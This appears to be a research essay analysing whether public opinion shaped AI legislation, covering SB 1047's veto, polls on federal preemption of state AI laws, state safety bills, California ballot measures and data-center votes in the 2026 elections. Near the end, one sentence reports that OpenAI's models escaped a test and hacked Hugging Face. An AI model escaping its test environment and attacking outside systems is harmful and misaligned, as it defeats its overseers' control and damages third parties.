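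Newsom's case was different because he alone decided. He also got fewer calls relative to the number of people he represents. A member of Michigan's lower house has about 90,000 constituents, so 22 calls is about one for every 4,000 people, compared with one for every 10,000 Californians from the sponsors' 4,000 calls to Newsom.

Politicians' impressions of public opinion may depend on who contacts them. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed sitting and aspiring state legislators in 2012 and 2014 (3,765 responses) and compared their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from a large national survey. The politicians had a fairly good idea of which districts were more conservative than others. But politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their own districts were, by more than 20 points on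 gun control.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that part of the reason is who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their US House member's office. The similar worry about SB 1047 is that Newsom heard constantly from investors and AI companies, and hardly at all from the millions of people who, polls suggested, approved of the bill.

More recent work supports a different explanation for such mistakes. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas describes research finding that unelected elites of all political leanings tended to assume the public agreed with them. A governor who worried about innovation might likewise assume that voters did too. Nobody seems to have asked Newsom or California's legislators to guess how many voters supported SB 1047, though the question would have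 been easy to ask and the answers revealing.

Politicians can also influence voters' opinions. In Broockman and Butler's *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, state legislators sent constituents letters with randomly varied content, some stating positions the voters were known to oppose. Many voters adopted their legislator's position, even when the letter barely explained it, and they did not think worse of the legislator for having disagreed with them.

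### Which findings apply to a governor with national ambitions

Most of this research is about legislators, who have small staffs, know little about opinion in their districts and share responsibility with dozens of colleagues. None of this was true of Newsom. He could read the polls on SB 1047 in the newspapers or pay for his own, so a lack of information, which mattered in New Mexico, probably doesn't explain the veto. The Michigan result also applies poorly to Newsom, who had about 1,200 bills to decide on in 2024 and may have been less likely than a state legislator to notice 22 calls.

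The letter experiment is a better guide. If voters will accept a state legislator's view on issues where they initially disagreed, a well-known governor could expect at least as much acceptance of his view on a bill most people had barely heard of. Democrats in the joint poll became less favourable to SB 1047 after learning, among other things, that Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Newsom might reasonably have thought that many Democrats who supported the bill would accept his reasons for vetoing it.

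Newsom's presidential ambitions changed which voters mattered. Democrats in other states knew even less about SB 1047 than Californians did, but a presidential rival could tell them about it at any point in the next four years. Arnold's theory therefore applies more strongly to Newsom than to an ordinary legislator, because presidential campaigns employ people to search an opponent's record for this kind of decision.

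In some respects, presidents are more comparable to a governor than state legislators are. *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2004), by Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts, compared presidents' budget proposals with public opinion and found that presidents followed opinion more on issues people knew from everyday life. Few voters have any experience of safety tests on large AI models.

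Olson's argument also gains strength at the national level. A presidential candidate needs large sums from donors, and many of the people with the most to lose from SB 1047 were among the Californians best able to give. Newsom's ambitions therefore gave him a reason to sign some AI law before 2028, but not necessarily SB 1047, though none of this shows what he was thinking.

### How much SB 1047 mattered to voters

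All these theories depend on whether voters cared enough to act. AIPI tried to measure this in July 2024 by asking how people would vote if their state representative supported SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute published the questionnaire, which breaks down the answers by party.

| Respondents | More likely to vote for the representative | More likely to vote against | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
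| All | 38% | 16% | 47% |
| Democrats | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| Independents | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Republicans | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Backing the bill appeared to give a representative a clear advantage of 22 points, with 38% saying it would win their vote and 16% saying they would hold it against their representative. But 59% had said they supported the bill, so at least a third of supporters did not say it would win their vote. By contrast, opponents of the bill (20%) only slightly outnumbered those who would hold a representative's support against them. That may mean that opponents felt more strongly, but the numbers are too noisy to be sure. Among Democrats, slightly more people said they would punish a representative for supporting the bill (11%) than said they opposed it (10%).

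Even the 22-point lead greatly overstates what would happen in an election. People often answer "more likely" to say that they approve. The answer doesn't commit them to anything, and the question mentions nothing else about the candidate. In a real election, a voter who likes SB 1047 also has views on rent, abortion and which party should run the state.

Many of the "more likely" answers also wouldn't have added votes, because the bill did best among Democrats, and loyal Democrats already vote for their party's legislators. The bill led by 14 points among independents and by only five among Republicans, whose votes would have been a gain for a Democratic legislator.

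Voters would also have to know what their representative had done. In a 2018 survey by Johns Hopkins University, fewer than one American in five could name their state legislators, let alone describe how they had voted. Suppose that 10% of voters in a district are undecided, that one in five of them learns of the vote on SB 1047, and that the bill wins over a net 22% of those. The representative gains

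0.10 × 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.0044

or less than half a percentage point. The first two figures are guesses, and the third takes AIPI's respondents at their word. A governor's veto gets more coverage than a legislator's vote, so more people might hear of it, but the other reasons for caution still apply.

Questions about the most important problem are a better test. When Emerson asked one in September 2025, AI was among the subjects outside the top five, which together made up 15% of answers. For 2024, the clearest indication is AIPI's own admission that AI was less salient than other political issues.

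Crime was a salient issue in California in 2024. That November, 68% of voters approved Proposition 36, which increased penalties for some theft and drug crimes, although Newsom had campaigned against it. Large retailers had helped pay to put it on the ballot. SB 1047 had comparable support in several polls, but voters did not raise the issue unprompted, and the bill's backers had no plan to take it to the ballot after the veto.

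Some voters can care strongly about an issue that ranks low overall. Most people never name gun rights as the country's biggest problem, yet politicians fear the minority who vote on them. Fifty thousand Californians who voted on SB 1047 alone would probably have worried Newsom more than a few million who mildly favoured it, but the polls contain no sign of such a group. He could also expect AI to become more important to voters before 2028, as it had by 2026.

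## Later AI disputes in which more voters were paying attention

If majorities get their way when voters are paying attention, they should have done better than they did on SB 1047 in later AI disputes where the public could see what was at stake. By the end of 2026, the disputes available for comparison included attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, safety bills in other states, proposed ballot measures in California and 41 local votes on data centers. The comparison is rough because each differed from SB 1047 in ways other than visibility.

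### Congress and state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. SB 53 was days away from its first vote in the California Senate, and the ban would have prevented the state from enforcing it.

The US Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The tally understates senators' support for the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it once he had lost. He had lost the day before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, backed out of a compromise with him that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety. Reports at the time attributed the ban's defeat to her change of mind and to pressure from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and children's safety groups.

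A Republican governor with no view on AI safety could still oppose the ban because it took power away from the states. The issue of states' rights divided Republicans, who controlled Congress, whereas the final votes on SB 1047 had split the California Legislature along party lines. The division among Republicans could explain the result even if no senator had looked at a poll.

Republicans soon tried again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Their leaders considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft was to exempt state laws on several subjects, including child safety and data center infrastructure, but the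 order included no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. This is better evidence than the Senate vote that salience matters, because an administration that disliked state AI laws chose to exempt those on two of the subjects that worried voters most.

The third attempt was bipartisan. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze would seem to cover SB 53, which is clearly a law on AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers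 of advanced AI.

In July the audits and transparency reports reappeared in a standalone House bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, but *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News) reported little progress. In late November, with SB 53 still in force, the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

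So most voters got what they wanted from Congress, but they wanted it not to act. Even popular changes to federal policy usually fail, according to Gilens and Page's figures, and a change that most people oppose is even less likely to pass. SB 1047's supporters needed a governor to sign a bill, whereas opponents of the override only had to keep enough members of Congress from agreeing on one.

It isn't clear that the public was paying much more attention, either. Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposed the override, said in a December 2025 press release that its campaign over the defence bill had produced more than 61,000 petition actions. That is about one for every 5,600 Americans. The petition for SB 1047 had 7,000 signers, which is also about one for every 5,600 Californians.

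### Why most voters could want a national policy and still oppose a ban

Both sides commissioned polls on the override, and the results seem to contradict each other as badly as those on SB 1047. In June 2025 TechNet, a trade group of technology executives that later opposed SB 53, announced that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. Days earlier, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights had reported that 59% opposed the ten-year ban. In November both sides polled voters again within the same few days. TechNet found that 75% wanted one national AI policy, while Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* shows that 52% would let states make their own AI laws and 35% would not.

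| Poll | What voters were choosing | National policy only, or no state laws | A role for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Whether to ban state AI rules for ten years | – | 59% |
| TechNet, June 2025 | Among options for regulating AI development | 76% | – |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Who should set AI policy | 75% | – |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states may make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% |
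| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether a federal standard should be the only one or a minimum | 34% | 53% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Whether to bar state laws, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16% | 70% |

These results are compatible, because people can want Congress to set rules without wanting to stop California from having any. In Demand Progress's poll, 86% of respondents also said that developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing a new model.

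The fifth row of the table shows how each camp got its headline. Both answers included a federal standard, so an industry group could have announced that 87% of voters chose one, while a campaign group could have announced that only 34% wanted to stop states from going further. Demand Progress also asked about the deal that some in Congress were proposing, in which a federal standard with transparency requirements would replace state laws. Support was no higher, at 31%, and 56% said that states should still be able to add their own rules.

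AIPI's 16% is much lower than the 35% in Demand Progress's poll, probably because half of AIPI's respondents chose the middle option. Without it, some of them would presumably have sided with the states because there was no federal law yet, and others with Congress because they wanted one eventually.

The TechNet releases leave out the wording of the main questions, so readers can't tell what options respondents heard about. The June finding that 70% favoured national standards also combined two claims, that the standards would be crucial for companies operating across state lines and that they could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Someone who wanted California to keep SB 53 could agree with both. In November TechNet reported that 49% preferred Congress to lead on AI policy, against 17% for the president and 14% for someone else. It announced this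 as Americans "overwhelmingly" preferring Congress, and the release gives no separate result for the states.

Common Sense Media's poll had the opposite slant. Its questions dealt at length with children and sexualised AI content, and 81% agreed with a statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". On a plainer question about the ban, a smaller majority of 59% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 50% opposed the ban and 31% supported it.

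Demand Progress made a worse error in its press release. It said that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose an override, but the questionnaire shows that the pollster asked this question only of people who had called themselves Democrats. The "independents" must be people the pollster classed as independent on some other basis. Judging from how little they changed the overall result, they made up perhaps a tenth of the 747 people who answered.

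More attention from voters may also weaken a majority that crosses party lines. When Demand Progress first asked whether states should be able to make AI laws, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. It later described the override as a Republican policy that Democrats were trying to keep out of the defence bill, and asked whether Democrats should refuse to support the bill over it. 71% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said yes. The second question was partly about funding the military, so the gaps between the parties aren't strictly comparable. But issues usually acquire party labels as they become prominent, and agreement across parties may not last long after that.

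### Two representatives who ignored their polls

The Tech Oversight Project released its poll of Obernolte's district in May 2026. On 4 June, the day the draft bill came out, it released a second poll, of 637 likely voters in Trahan's district. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) gives the results side by side.

| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Against weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
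| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Against weakening laws on AI chatbots | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

The opposition was stronger in Trahan's district, but there too chatbots had a larger effect than catastrophic risk on how people said they would vote. At least one question about Trahan was as loaded as those about Obernolte. It was about her backing policies favored by the technology executives who were funding "President Trump's ballroom and campaign". Only 51% had serious concerns, a low share for a question linking a Massachusetts Democrat to Trump.

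Neither member gave up on the draft. They may have distrusted polls from a group campaigning against them, or doubted that anyone would remember the issue in November. The draft stalled anyway, but more likely because of resistance from other House Democrats, unions and consumer groups than because of two district polls.

### Safety laws that passed without much public attention

New York and Illinois both passed laws on the safety of advanced AI models, although the subject was not a major public issue in either state. These cases fit poorly with the idea that a majority gets its way only when voters are paying attention.

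New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Like Newsom, she ended up with a milder law, but she got it sooner because she negotiated changes instead of vetoing the bill. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. An Anthropic employee told GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, that it was "the strongest AI safety bill".

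A leading AI company was therefore praising the strictest law of its kind. This fits the explanation that the companies' attitude mattered most for SB 53. Once California had a law that some large developers could accept, other states could copy it or build on it with less political risk, whether or not voters noticed.

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate was about to debate an economic development bill that would require large AI developers to write safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider further rules, such as outside audits. The MassINC Polling Group found that 75% of the state's voters supported the AI proposal. Anthropic paid for the poll and supported the bill, whereas in 2024 people would have suspected a company-funded poll of being biased against regulation.

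The 75% is close to what other pollsters found when they described the benefits of such rules and left out the objections. GBH does not give the question, but it reports that support for nine specific regulations, such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and paying up to $1 million per violation, averaged 56%. The 19-point gap suggests that many people liked the idea of regulating AI more than the particular rules proposed. The same could have been true of SB 1047, although several of its parts were more popular than the whole bill in AIPI's July 2024 poll.

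### California's ballot measures

Ballot measures would have let Californians vote on AI rules directly. In late 2025 Ballotpedia (2025) described several proposed AI initiatives, including two rival measures about children, one from Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, and one from OpenAI. Steyer's would have barred children from some AI systems, while OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, according to CalMatters. Each provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would win.

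The California Chamber of Commerce opposed Steyer's measure early, warning that it "could easily push the AI industry out of California" and would undermine the guidelines Newsom had signed in September. The Chamber had opposed SB 53, the most prominent AI law he signed that month, but was now apparently using it as a reason not to go further.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and banned advertising targeted at children, among other things (Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*). In March, a coalition of other advocates that included EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules.

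An ordinary initiative needed about 547,000 valid signatures to reach the 2026 ballot, nearly 80 times as many as SB 1047's supporters had collected on their petition. In July, Hackeling (2026) announced in *Initiative*, an official notice to county election offices, that Steyer's original proposal had fallen short. In a second notice in August, Hackeling announced that a measure to regulate nonprofit research organisations, filed by the mother of a former OpenAI employee who had died, had also fallen short. The proposal closest to SB 1047, for a state AI safety commission, does not seem to have reached the ballot either.

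The Legislature dealt with children's use of chatbots instead. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025, after lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED. On 10 September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after ChatGPT allegedly coached him.

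As with SB 1047 and SB 53, a veto was followed about a year later by a law on the same subject that a former opponent could accept. But Adam's Law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm, whereas SB 53 mostly left liability out. Voters could easily picture a chatbot harming a child, and supporters could point to a real, named victim, which SB 1047's supporters never could.

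Voter attention wasn't the only difference, since OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families and had just been through a contest over ballot measures. That attention also didn't keep companies out of the negotiations. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part. Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

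### What AI did in the 2026 elections

Whether AI appeared to be a major issue in the November 2026 elections depended on how pollsters asked. The economy was the most important issue for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% chose AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option offered (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters.

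A voter who puts the economy first can still call data centers a major factor, especially if she thinks they raise her electricity bill. Cygnal's question is the better guide for politicians wondering whether a vote on AI could lose them an election, though it may miss voters who rank AI a close second.

Voters did act on their opinions when they could vote on data centers directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike. These places were not typical of the country, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if it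 already has a dispute over a data center. Even so, majorities usually get their way far less often when legislators decide.

There is much less evidence that AI changed anyone's choice of candidate. CBS found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centers during their campaigns; Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, started with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties, so it is hard to tell from the overall result whether its money worked.

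In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note that AI was rarely a major issue in the campaign, but they expect the new Congress's Democratic majorities to greatly affect the industry. Politicians can thus change AI policy after an election that voters decided on other issues.

None of this measures concern about catastrophic risk. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt the world was slipping out of their control. Young union members told him they feared for their careers. In Cygnal's focus groups, people complained that data centers were soulless buildings where nobody works. People in Mills's account brought up jobs, electricity, water and surveillance, but nobody mentioned a voter worried about biological weapons.

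Catastrophic risk became more concrete that summer. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident apparently did more than polls to change OpenAI's position. On 18 September, Newsom, in his last months as governor, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

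The candidates to succeed Newsom were more cautious. That same day, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Xavier Becerra, the Democrat, nor Steve Hilton, the Republican, had committed to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for. They had had only hours to consider those two, but AI safety had been a public issue in California for more than two years. Even with less than seven weeks until the election and polls showing wide support for such rules, both candidates seem to have thought it safe to stay vague.
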